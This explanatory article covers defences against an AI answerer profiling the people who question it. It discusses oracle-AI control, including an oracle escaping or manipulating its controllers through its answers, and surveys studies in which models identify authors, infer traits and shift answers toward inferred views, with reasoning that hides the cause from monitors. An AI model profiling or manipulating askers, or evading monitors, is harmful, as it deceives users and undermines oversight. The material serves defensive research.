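# Stripping identifying signal from questions before an AI answers them

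## Why a question might be stripped before an AI sees it

A question's subject, assumptions, spelling and tone all reveal something about the person who asks it, and a capable AI system could use what it infers to steer whoever reads the answer. Stripping a question means removing or altering those traces before the system receives the text, while leaving enough for a useful reply. The idea combines earlier AI safety research on systems that can only answer questions with earlier work on the law and engineering of anonymous data.

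### The oracle and its one channel

Safety researchers call a system of that kind an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and examines ways to control it. The idea is appealing because a system without internet access, money or machinery has far fewer ways to do harm. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

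In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that the box confining the oracle works perfectly. The oracle can still affect the world through what it writes. It might trick its controllers, feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail them, or give answers whose consequences indirectly lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke modelled the oracle as an agent that gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and assumed that at least one of its possible outputs would let it escape. They concluded that any intelligent oracle in that position would choose such an output. They made this pessimistic assumption deliberately, acknowledging that nobody knows how easily answers alone can manipulate people, and reasoned that a design that holds up against an arbitrarily capable oracle will also hold up against a weaker one.

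Even a system that isn't trying to escape could use the same channel to win users' approval, keep them coming back or sway their decisions. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, is already close to this. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite it as a present-day failure that can hurt psychologically vulnerable people. Users also supply plenty of material for a system to use. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about with either an AI or what they believed was a human. Those who talked to the AI sent more messages that treated their partner as an oracle.

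Most proposed remedies target the oracle's incentives or its output, and Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed one of each. Their counterfactual oracle receives a reward only in rare episodes, called erasures, when no human reads the answer and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The reward is $R = I_E \, S(F, o)$, where $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer, $S$ is a scoring rule that rewards an honest estimate most, and $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. Whenever a person reads the answer, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero, so it gains nothing by manipulating the reader. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, which in the extreme case are just yes and no.

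Both designs limit the questions people can ask. The counterfactual oracle needs a question that a machine can later score, and its answer describes a world in which nobody saw that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero in episodes where the forecast was erased, but not in the others, because publishing the forecast changed the profits. The low-bandwidth oracle needs someone to decide in advance which answers are safe. A request for advice about a disagreement at work fits neither design well, because no machine can readily score the advice and a yes or no omits most of what the person needs.

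Bengio and colleagues try to remove the motive itself, whereas earlier oracle work, by their account, tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. They propose training a predictor so that the consequences of its answers never feed back into training, which should leave it with no preference among those consequences. If that worked completely, nobody would need to hide the asker from it. But their safety proof rests on assumptions about the training process, and they give only a set of requirements for one central step, separating factual statements from mere claims in the source texts. Stripping therefore makes sense while nobody can be sure that an answering system has no such preferences.

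Stripping a question limits the information that goes into an AI system. A system that let no information out would be useless, because people must at least observe a system to benefit from it. But a system also needs some information about what would persuade a person in order to persuade them, so a designer who wants to confine it has reason to withhold information about people as well as restrict its outputs. Designers can't withhold everything, because even the quirks of a system's design hold clues about the people who designed it. Withholding some information may still help with systems that are capable but not overwhelmingly so.

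Today's language models have already lost most of that protection, because they learned from an enormous body of human writing. Editing a question can't remove what a model has learned about how people in general respond to flattery or fear. It can only limit what the model learns about one particular person at one particular moment. But Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that frontier models can often name the author of a single text, and that having an AI rewrite the text helps only partly. How much more persuasive personal detail makes an answer is a separate question, which experiments on personalised persuasion try to measure.

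### Four roles and a pharmacist

The asker is the person whose question goes to the AI. The sanitizer is a trusted person, program or model that alters the question before the AI sees it. The answerer is the AI that receives the altered question and may profile the asker, which means inferring the asker's identity, traits, beliefs or weaknesses. The reader is whoever reads the answer. The asker and reader are usually the same person, but one kind of protection depends on separating them.

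Consider this question:

> "Hiya, I'm the only night pharmacist at a wee island hospital. My boss reckons we can skip kidney dosing of blood thinners for over-80s. Am I daft to push back??"

Kidney dosing means adjusting a drug's dose to how well the patient's kidneys clear it. Kidney function tends to decline with age, so the adjustment is most likely to matter for patients over 80. Less than half of the text describes the clinical problem.

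| Words | What they suggest about the asker | What the answer needs from them |
|---|---|---|
| "Hiya", "wee", "reckons", "daft", "??" | Probably Scottish or Northern Irish, informal, perhaps rattled | Nothing, except possibly the country, since clinical guidance varies |
| "I'm the only night pharmacist" | Job, shift and isolation, in a description that may fit one person | The profession, to pitch the answer at the right level |
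| "at a wee island hospital" | One of a small number of workplaces | Usually nothing, unless the hospital is slow to get blood results at night |
| "My boss reckons we can" | A dispute with a superior | Nothing for the clinical point, a good deal for advice on how to object |
| "skip kidney dosing of blood thinners for over-80s" | Contact with elderly patients, and a questionable local practice | All of it, plus the name of the drug, which is missing |
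| "Am I daft to push back??" | Self-doubt and a wish for reassurance | The request for a verdict |

The slang and the doubled question mark are style signal, which is what the wording, spelling, punctuation and sentence structure reveal about the asker. The job, the island and the dispute are content signal, which comes from the subject, facts, assumptions and concerns in the question. A real message would also come with context signal, such as an account name, the time it was sent or a language setting. Rewording the question can't remove this signal because it is separate from the text.

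A sanitizer might reduce the pharmacist's question to "Is it safe to omit kidney-based dose adjustment of anticoagulants in patients over 80?" (Anticoagulants are blood thinners.) This removes nearly everything personal, though some content signal survives because few people outside medicine would ask this question. It changes the question slightly, because the pharmacist also wanted to know whether to stand up to a manager. An AI that isn't told about the manager can't suggest how to put the objection or whom to call for support.

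Stripping the question gives the asker some protection from manipulation. From the original text, an AI trying to influence the asker can infer that they are an isolated professional who doubts their own judgement and is at odds with a superior. It could flatter them out of their doubt and present itself as their only ally on the night shift, or it could side with the boss and make a dangerous shortcut feel like good teamwork. If it sees only the stripped version, it has to write for anyone who might plausibly have asked.

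### Three aims that come apart

Someone may anonymize a question to hide who is asking, what sort of person is asking, or that two questions came from the same person. European data-protection authorities made nearly the same distinctions for datasets. The *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), by an EU advisory body called the Article 29 Working Party, tests each technique against three risks: singling out (isolating the records that identify one individual), linkability (connecting records that concern the same person or group) and inference (deducing an attribute with significant probability). The match is loose because the authorities had tables of records in mind, and a question is a few lines of prose. But with questions too, a technique can protect against one risk and fail against another, in roughly the same ways.

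Suppose a sanitizer removes just the words "only" and "island" from the pharmacist's message. Many hospital pharmacists could now have sent it, so the answerer can no longer single out the sender. But it can still tailor its answer to a pharmacist, probably Scottish, who is in conflict with the boss and short of confidence. The Working Party described the same gap in k-anonymity, a technique that coarsens records until each person shares the same attributes with a group of a chosen size, k. An observer cannot pick out one member of the group, but can still learn any trait that all of them share.

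The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. A hospital's software could reduce the pharmacist's message to the bare clinical question, then send it under the pharmacist's named login. The wording would no longer show any self-doubt, but the AI would still know who was asking.

Linking is probably the easiest risk to neglect. In 2006 the internet company AOL released twenty million search keywords from more than 650,000 users, and its only precaution was to replace each user ID with a number. The Working Party recounts that the number kept each person's searches together, and the public identified and located some of those people. A pharmacist who sends all her questions under one pseudonym runs a similar risk. If one question mentions ferry cancellations, another the night rota, and a third a rare condition in the family, the answerer can combine these details. A pattern can link records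 even without a number. Netflix once released over 100 million film ratings after removing customers' identities and slightly altering the scores. Researchers found that eight ratings, with dates known to within 14 days, were enough to pick out 99% of the user records uniquely. That figure does not transfer to questions, but a person's recurring interests could plausibly link their questions in the same way.

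Sending every question in a fresh, unnamed session hinders that accumulation, but it doesn't help when a single question is enough to identify its sender. *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says anonymous data must not contain a unique combination of attributes that singles out one individual. A question that mentions being "the only night pharmacist" at an island hospital comes close to containing one.

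The aims are also not fully independent. An answerer that can name the asker of two questions has linked them, and one that links enough questions may work out the asker's name. For manipulation, the asker's traits seem to matter most directly. A name helps a manipulator mainly by leading to traits that the model already associates with it, and linking helps by letting the model gather more traits. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that an oracle whose reward spans many questions might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination. Linking would also help an answerer aim such a series at a particular person, which is hard to do if it cannot tell which questions come from the same person.

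### The measures

Style disguise replaces words like "reckons" and "daft" with neutral ones and standardizes spelling and sentence structure without changing the subject. In rephrasing, a trusted model rewrites the question, keeping the problem but removing as many personal details as it can. A template avoids free writing altogether, because the pharmacist picks the drug, the age band and the proposed change from lists or fills in restricted fields. Pooling collects questions from many askers and forwards them together, or merges similar ones, so the answerer cannot tell who sent which. Rotating the readers sends each answer to someone the answerer could not predict, perhaps a duty pharmacist at another hospital, so flattery meant for the asker reaches the wrong person.

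### The usual adversary and this one

Most of these techniques will be familiar to anyone who has deleted a name before pasting a letter into a chatbot, or opened a throwaway account. Here the adversary is the model that answers the question, whereas in ordinary chatbot privacy it is the company that runs the service or an eavesdropper.

The distinction has a counterpart in law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has updated the 2014 opinion in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it adopted in July for public consultation. The guidelines center on the question "for whom is the data intended to be anonymous?" The Working Party had held that event-level data remain personal for every party as long as anyone keeps the originals. The Board instead assesses anonymity from the perspective of each relevant party, so the same text can be anonymous for one and personal for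 another. This approach suits stripping much better, because a hospital can keep a complete log of who asked what and still hide the asker from the answerer, provided the log never reaches the answerer.

Keeping identifying information from the model takes different measures than keeping it from an eavesdropper or the company. Encryption in transit stops an eavesdropper, but the model still has to read the question to answer it. An intermediary that removes the account name and network address but forwards the text verbatim hinders the company's record-keeping, while the model still reads about the wee island hospital. Conversely, a company can know who pays the bill without passing any of that to the model. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) treats it as an open design question whether an AI should be permitted to use a person's query history, subscription tier or available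 private information.

Anonymity also depends on the adversary's skill. The Board cites a case in which the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a press release contained personal data. The Court judged it from the standpoint of investigative journalists, who would receive it and who research better than the average person. By the same logic, the test for a stripped question is what a frontier model can infer from it, so a human colleague's judgment that it is anonymous is weak evidence.

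The Board defines a person as identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A company that profiles its customers usually stores the profile and acts on it later, so limits on how long it may keep conversations help protect them. But the answering model can treat the pharmacist differently in the reply it is writing, before any deletion rule applies.

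## What a strong model can learn from a question

Style, content and context signal need different defences, so it helps to define them precisely. Suppose a perfect paraphraser puts the pharmacist's message into someone else's words without changing its meaning. Content signal is whatever the answerer can still infer about the asker from the paraphrase. Style signal is whatever it could infer from the original but not from the paraphrase. Context signal is whatever the answerer would still have if the message arrived blank.

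By this test, the pharmacist's slang is still style, and the job, the island and the dispute are still content, but "Am I daft to push back??" is both. A faithful paraphrase can drop the word "daft" but must keep the question of whether the asker would be wrong to object, which shows the self-doubt. A tool that disguises only style would leave in place what may be the asker's most exploitable trait. Context signal can also reveal what a sanitizer removed from the text. For example, a message that arrives at 3 a.m. suggests a night shift even without the word "night".

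Content signal also includes information the asker never wrote down. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe how a model first extracts the facts a user stated, then combines them with general knowledge to reach conclusions the user didn't state. In their example, someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. The request describes neither the person's role nor their relationship with their manager, but a model can plausibly infer both, along with something about the person's health. Similarly, a model can conclude from the pharmacist's statement that they are the only one on nights that they have no colleague to consult. A sanitizer that looks only for stated personal details may miss the facts that support such conclusions.

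### Naming the author of one text

To name an asker, a model has to match the text to someone it already knows of or can look up. Linking texts to the same author takes at least two texts, but the model doesn't need to know who wrote them. Inferring traits requires neither a second text nor prior knowledge of the asker, so it can work on a stranger's first question.

In a widely noticed case in April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words from an unpublished draft about a foreign political comedy to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and it named her as the most likely author. She wrote in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that she had used an incognito chat with memory switched off, and that she got the same answer from a friend's computer and through the API. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Opus 4.7 also named her from a school progress report and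 from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, though it needed about 500 words to identify her from a fantasy novel.

One person's informal test leaves room for other explanations. A reader suggested that the model guessed Piper because she is known for setting this kind of puzzle. Another reader repeated the test and at first got different names. They traced these to a list of favourite writers in their account settings, so context signal had contaminated a test of style. After they deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper.

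Desai and colleagues ran a controlled version in November 2026. They gave each model a single text and asked it to name the author, list the clues that pointed to that person and state its confidence. The model had no web access, tools, writing samples or list of candidates. Their largest collection held 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public, so no model could have memorized the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the test, named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews. That figure allows for abbreviated first names and missing middle names; with exact matching it was 50.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 22.3%, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%.

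Another task in the same study was to give the username behind recent Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2 got 31% right. A username may lead to years of other posts, which are probably more useful to a manipulator than a legal name alone.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also a good guide to which of its guesses were right. On the public texts, about a quarter of its responses stated a confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right. A model could exploit this by tailoring its reply only when it was confident of the asker's name. The overall accuracy therefore understates the risk to the people a model does recognize.

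Style and content seem to work together. In one case, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of a paper on economic growth and wellbeing. It cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and a specialist view of the long-run evidence, which left only a few candidates. British spelling and faintly non-native syntax then ruled out most of those. In the pharmacist's message, a rare job similarly narrows the candidates, and dialect narrows them further.

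Such explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer. Piper thought the models' reasons for naming her were often nonsensical, and suspected that the models had made them up afterwards. Identification rates are firmer evidence that content matters. Among the published reviews in Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not.

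Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tried to measure how well content alone identifies an author. They gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, only a paper's title and abstract and asked it to pick the author from five researchers in the same field. It chose correctly 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11%, which is below chance and therefore a poor baseline. Gloire and Mitra attribute the model's accuracy to the way researchers frame problems, and say they excluded stylistic cues. But an abstract is in its authors' own words, so some style probably got through.

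The model's shortlist contained the true author 84% of the time when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, but only 51% to 62% of the time when all five worked on similar problems. A question is likewise easier to attribute when few other people would plausibly ask it, and removing the pharmacist's dialect does little to change that.

### Short texts and unfamiliar people

In Desai and colleagues' results, models do worse on short texts and almost never name people they have no prior information about. Both limits matter a great deal for questions. The table gives Fable 5.2's results for groups of texts that differ in one of these respects.

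| Texts | Author named correctly |
|---|---|
| Stories under 500 words | 13.8% |
| Stories over 4,000 words | 43.3% |
| Reddit comments from accounts with no activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit comments from accounts with 1 to 50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit comments from accounts with over 500 posts there | 69% |
| Stories by authors without a profile on Goodreads, a book-review site | 4% |
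| Stories by authors with over 10,000 Goodreads ratings | 100% |

The length comparison rests on only 29 short stories and 30 long ones, and longer stories may tend to come from better-known authors. But the difference went in the same direction for every model. Fable 5.2 also named the writers of 68% of a set of privately contributed reviews, but only 31% of the much shorter meta-reviews, which summarize other people's reviews. However, just two people wrote all the meta-reviews.

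The pharmacist's message is 30 words long, while the shortest story in the collection had 181. If the trend continues below that length, a model would probably seldom name the author of a single short question. But the trend is an average, and a short text with one unique fact can identify its author better than a long, bland one. The pharmacist's message may contain such a fact.

The researchers gave each model a name or username and asked it to rate from 0 to 3 how well it knew that person. The ratings predicted very well whether the model could identify the person. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it had rated 0 and 76% of those it had rated 3, probably because it was trained on a lot of writing by the reviewers it rated highly. ICML reviewers tend to publish extensively under their own names, which makes them unusually easy to recognize. Most chatbot users have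 published far less. Extra reasoning helps a model identify accounts it knows slightly, but hardly helps with accounts it doesn't know.

Once a model has learned enough from someone's posts to name them, they can do little about it, because deleting the posts doesn't remove what the model has learned. Anyone else has real protection from being named in this way, at least for now. That probably includes the pharmacist, unless they post a lot on a pharmacy forum.

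This protection is incomplete. Opus 4.7 could not name Piper's friends who had published little, but when she gave it a close friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group, both close to the friend. She thinks people pick up habits of style from their social circles. If so, a wrong name can still reveal an asker's circle, and a manipulator could use that to guess the asker's likely loyalties and interests.

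### What web search adds

A model that can search the web can identify an asker even if it didn't read their writing in training. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a language model summarize each user's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users, or 67%, and 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

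Those users were easy to identify because they had made no effort to hide and the agent had their whole posting history. A second test was closer to a conversation with a chatbot. It used partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their research. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past projects, and it proposed 11 names. The researchers had no answer key, so they checked the names by hand and judged 9 of them correct.

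They also built a system for matching accounts across sites. A language model extracts facts and habits from each person's posts, a similarity search finds the closest profiles in the other collection, and a stronger model compares the best candidates and assigns a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system matched 45.1% of the Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. A method adapted from the Netflix research matched 0.1%. Without the final comparison by a reasoning model, the new system matched only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from that step, which human investigators used to do.

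Matching Reddit users across different film communities was much harder. At the same precision, the system found 2.8% of the true pairs, probably in part because conversation about films contains fewer biographical facts than a career history. Questions to a chatbot probably vary in the same way, and those about film endings would give a linking system far less identifying information than the pharmacist's questions about work.

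Obscurity is less likely to keep a person from being named when a model can search the web. The pharmacist might never have posted online and still appear on the hospital's staff page. An agent could conceivably find them from one sentence by searching for pharmacists at small island hospitals, though Lermen and colleagues did not test single questions. Removing "only", "night" and "island" would probably hinder such a search more than neutralizing the slang.

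### A name that arrives with the question

Sometimes a model doesn't need to infer who wrote a text because it can see the user's account details. During an early run of their experiment, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quote the account holder's email address while naming the author of a text that the account holder had written. To keep such information from the models, the researchers ran nearly all their naming tests through an API.

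Claude Code puts the email address of a logged-in account into the text that the model receives. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes this and other ways a model can learn who is asking. A model working on someone's computer may also find a name in personal files or in the settings of Git, a program that records changes to code.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether a name changes the answers. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, 70 of which belonged to well-known people in AI. The average differences were small, but some individuals got noticeably different treatment. On borderline harmful requests, Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion 7.3 percentage points less often than average if the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more often if the user appeared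 to be the linguist Emily Bender. The model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned who the user was, so a monitor that read the reasoning would usually have missed the cause.

The experiment's strongest effects were for people who appeared in the model's training data. But invented people with an AI organization's email address also got somewhat different answers than the general population did. Although the experiment doesn't show manipulation, it does show that an affiliation can matter even when the model has no information about the person.

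### The asker nobody has heard of

Most askers have published too little for a model to recognize them, but it can still infer personal attributes from what they write. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab and colleagues, established the usual way of testing this. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts their prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert investigator playing a guessing game. The model reads one person's Reddit comments, reasons about both the information and the language in them, and gives its three best guesses for an attribute. As Lermen and colleagues point out, a skilled human could pick up the same clues, so the main change is that a model does it far more cheaply.

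A model can infer a personal attribute from text that isn't directly about it. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models could reliably infer people's politics from forum discussions that were not explicitly political. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers combined the models' guesses from several texts by the same user.

People may write differently when they want help from a chatbot than when they argue on a forum, so studies of real chatbot logs are better evidence here. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people who also took a personality test. They trained a classifier to sort users into three classes on each of the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. It beat random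 guessing in multiple cases. Accuracy varied by topic, and for extraversion it was 44% better than the baseline on conversations about relationships and personal reflection.

Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that a classifier predicted personality traits from chat history with a best accuracy of 61%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three equally common classes. The classifier did well on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and worked best with a longer chat history. It was a small model of a type that dates from 2019, so a frontier model might do considerably better.

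A newer model is not necessarily a good judge of personality, however. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three general-purpose models 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and found that the models had limited ability to infer the speakers' traits. Those models are now old, and the speakers' own scores came from a ten-item questionnaire, which is a rough measure. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues got better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They asked seven commercial models to score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries, and the scores converged with the people's own reports. Both kinds of material encourage people to talk about themselves much more than a question about drug doses does, which is one reason to expect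 a model to learn less about personality from such a question.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models can infer political views from chatbot logs. For two weeks, 38 people used a chatbot, averaging 90 queries each. Models then described each person's politics from the log, and 71% of participants judged GPT 4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4's. When a model correctly inferred someone's politics, its explanations of political topics moved closer to that person's views, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. They did not move closer when the model could not infer the person's views.

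That result links profiling to a change in the answer, which most studies of inference leave out. The same experiment shows that profiling does not explain all flattery. Jain and colleagues also measured how readily models agreed with people who asked for personal advice. A stored profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable, but a synthetic conversation unrelated to the user also made it 9% more agreeable. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the user's conversations or the stored profile.

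Knowing a person's emotional needs may be more useful to a manipulator than knowing their politics. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) compares 168 people's survey answers with their ChatGPT histories. People with high attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being abandoned or unloved, depended more on ChatGPT and engaged with it more emotionally. The study looked for associations and did not test whether a model could infer the trait from the history. But a model that noticed the pattern could identify the people most likely to come back to it for reassurance.

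Nearly all these results come from many messages by the same person. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead gave 18 models single questions with no explicit demographic clues, such as what to know before going on a cruise. For each of the 212 questions, they asked the models to infer the asker's gender, race, wealth, location and education. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 offered a guess almost every time. One model guessed that the cruise question came from a wealthy, educated white woman from a city, partly because it associated women with planning ahead. Across the whole set, most models tended to guess that the asker was a man, and nearly all tended to guess that the asker was white, urban and well educated. GPT-5 almost always declined to guess, though that may reflect caution more than inability.

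Panda and colleagues counted every guess as an error and did not check any against a real asker. Their figures therefore measure how often models guess, and a model that always guesses "urban" has learned nothing from the question. An unfounded guess can still do harm, because the researchers also found that inferred demographics can change the reply. Stripping can't prevent this, since these questions had no identifying signal left to strip. Telling the models to abstain substantially reduced the guessing, but a manipulative model could ignore the instruction.

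## How to measure what a stripped question still reveals

A sanitizer can be judged by how much better an attacker guesses after reading the stripped question than before. The attacker is whoever does the profiling, normally the answerer, and may want the asker's name, a trait, or a link to a question the same person asked yesterday. The smaller the improvement, the better the sanitizer prevents profiling. The attacker's success rate can't show by itself whether the sanitizer works, because a model that always guesses "urban" will usually be right in a country where most people live in cities.

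### Counting the people who could have asked

A simple measure of anonymity is the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent a message. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity* (2002), trace this concept to Chaum's 1988 work on networks that hide which participant sent a message. The pharmacist's original message may have a set of one, which means no anonymity, while thousands of clinicians could have sent the stripped version.

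The count treats everyone in the set as equally likely. Serjantov and Danezis showed how badly this can mislead, using a pool mix, a relay that forwards a random selection of its messages each round and holds the rest back. Any message might have been waiting since the first round, so everyone who has ever used the relay stays in the set. The set grows without limit, although most people in it are very unlikely to be the sender. Similarly, a journalist could have asked the stripped question about anticoagulants, but that hardly protects the pharmacist if the answerer thinks a journalist is unlikely to have asked it.

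Their alternative is the entropy of the attacker's beliefs,

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the attacker gives to asker $x$ after seeing the message. It measures roughly how many bits of information the attacker still needs to identify the sender. Eight equally likely askers give 3 bits, and certainty gives 0.

*Towards measuring anonymity* (Díaz, Seys and colleagues, 2002) divides this entropy by its maximum for a set of that size, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The paper suggests a minimum of roughly 0.8 but warns that the right figure depends on the system. A score of about 0.8 can describe very different situations. With two possible senders, it means the attacker gives one of them a probability of 75%; if both were equally likely, the score would be a perfect 1. With ten, it can mean the attacker gives three people 25% each and the other seven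 under 4% each.

Entropy can also rise when the attacker learns something. Suppose the attacker is the answerer, and it expects a certain nurse to send 90% of a ward's questions. If it receives a question that only a pharmacist would ask, it can rule out the nurse, but it may be more uncertain than before because several pharmacists could have sent it. Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007), in *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?*, call it a common misconception that more information always lowers this entropy. Only the average entropy over all possible messages is guaranteed not to rise.

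### Leakage as a better guess

Even the average reduction in entropy can be a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve with a single guess. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) illustrates this with an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. In one version, the secret is 64 random bits. An all-or-nothing system publishes the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise publishes the number 1. A nine-bit system always publishes the first nine bits. The all-or-nothing system reduces the average entropy by about 8.2 bits and the nine-bit system by 9, so the all-or-nothing system looks slightly safer. But it reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while an observer of the nine-bit system has a 1 in $2^{55}$ chance of guessing it. A sanitizer that usually works but occasionally forwards a question unchanged is like the all-or-nothing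 system.

Quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that studies such leaks, therefore often measures the attacker's chance of guessing right. Before any message arrives, the best strategy is to name the likeliest asker, which succeeds with probability $\max_x p(x)$. After seeing message $y$, the best strategy is to name the asker most likely to have sent it. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, give the average success of this strategy as

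$$V = \sum_y \max_x \, p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

where $p(x)$ is now the probability before the message arrives, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a question from asker $x$ reaches the answerer as message $y$. Leakage, in bits, is $\log_2\big(V / \max_x p(x)\big)$, so each bit doubles the attacker's chance. Braun and colleagues credit this definition to Smith.

Suppose eight people, four on each of two wards, are equally likely to have asked a question. Without any message, an attacker's best guess is right 1 time in 8. If the raw question always identifies its writer, there are eight possible messages, each contributing $1/8$ to the attacker's chance of being right. The attacker is then always right, an eightfold gain, so the leakage is 3 bits. If a rewrite reveals only the ward, there are two possible messages, each again contributing $1/8$. The best guess is then right 1 time in 4, double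 the chance without a message, so the leakage is 1 bit. A rewrite that is the same for all eight people leaks nothing.

An attacker may care more about a trait than about the name. If everyone on one ward is newly qualified and everyone on the other is experienced, the answerer can tell for certain from the same rewrite whether the person asking is newly qualified or experienced. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), handle such cases with a gain function, which sets the value to the attacker of each possible guess, given the truth. It can reward the attacker for guessing a property of the secret, getting part of it right, or succeeding within several tries.

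Alvim and colleagues also show why a leak measured in bits should be reported with the actual probabilities. They imagine a database of 1,000 users' random passwords and a program that reveals one of them. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing one user's password, when the guesser can choose which user, rises from about 1 in 1,000 to certainty. Both are leaks of 10 bits. For an asker, a one-bit leak could mean a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, or from 40% to 80%. The difference between the probabilities can also mislead, because a rise from almost nothing to 30% is arguably far more serious than one from 40% to 70%.

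### Two limits that hold for any attacker

Processing a message cannot add information about its sender. This rule is called the data processing inequality, and Issa and colleagues prove a version of it for maximal leakage, their measure of the largest leakage about any trait or secret connected with the input. If a rewrite depends on the asker only through the original question, it leaks no more than the original did, because anyone with the original could produce the rewrite themselves and make any guess it allows. The answerer's reasoning is also processing, so it can't extract more about the asker than the rewrite contains, however long it thinks. It can still combine the rewrite with what it already knows.

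The rule applies only if the sanitizer has no other information about the asker. A rewriting model with access to earlier conversations could add "for a hospital pharmacist" to a question that never mentioned the job. The rule also concerns the best possible guess, and real models fall short of that. A rewrite that sets out the facts clearly could therefore help a weak profiler. The matching system built by Lermen and colleagues starts with a similar step, in which a language model extracts facts from people's posts.

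The other limit depends on how many different messages can reach the answerer. With $M$ possible messages, the attacker's average chance of success rises at most $M$-fold, so the leakage is at most $\log_2 M$ bits. This is because $p(y\mid x)$ is never more than 1, so each message adds at most $\max_x p(x)$ to the sum for $V$, and $M$ messages add at most $M \max_x p(x)$. The ward rewrite reaches this limit, since it has two possible messages and doubles the attacker's chance. Braun and colleagues give the precise maximum factor, the sum over messages of the largest $p(y\mid x)$. It is often well below $M$ when the sanitizer randomizes its output.

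This limit holds however intelligent the attacker is, which makes it especially useful against an attacker as capable as a frontier model. Issa and colleagues show that it holds for any trait the attacker wants to infer, even if the attacker chooses the trait after reading the message or gets several guesses. Alvim and colleagues extend it to secrets that the sanitizer never handles. For example, a question correlated with something about a patient or a colleague can't leak more about that person than the limit allows.

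For free text, though, the limit is too high to be useful. Even if the pharmacist knew only 1,000 words, there would be $10^{90}$ possible sequences of 30 words, which puts the limit at about 299 bits. Singling out one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits. The limit is useful when the asker has few possible messages to choose from, as with a fixed form.

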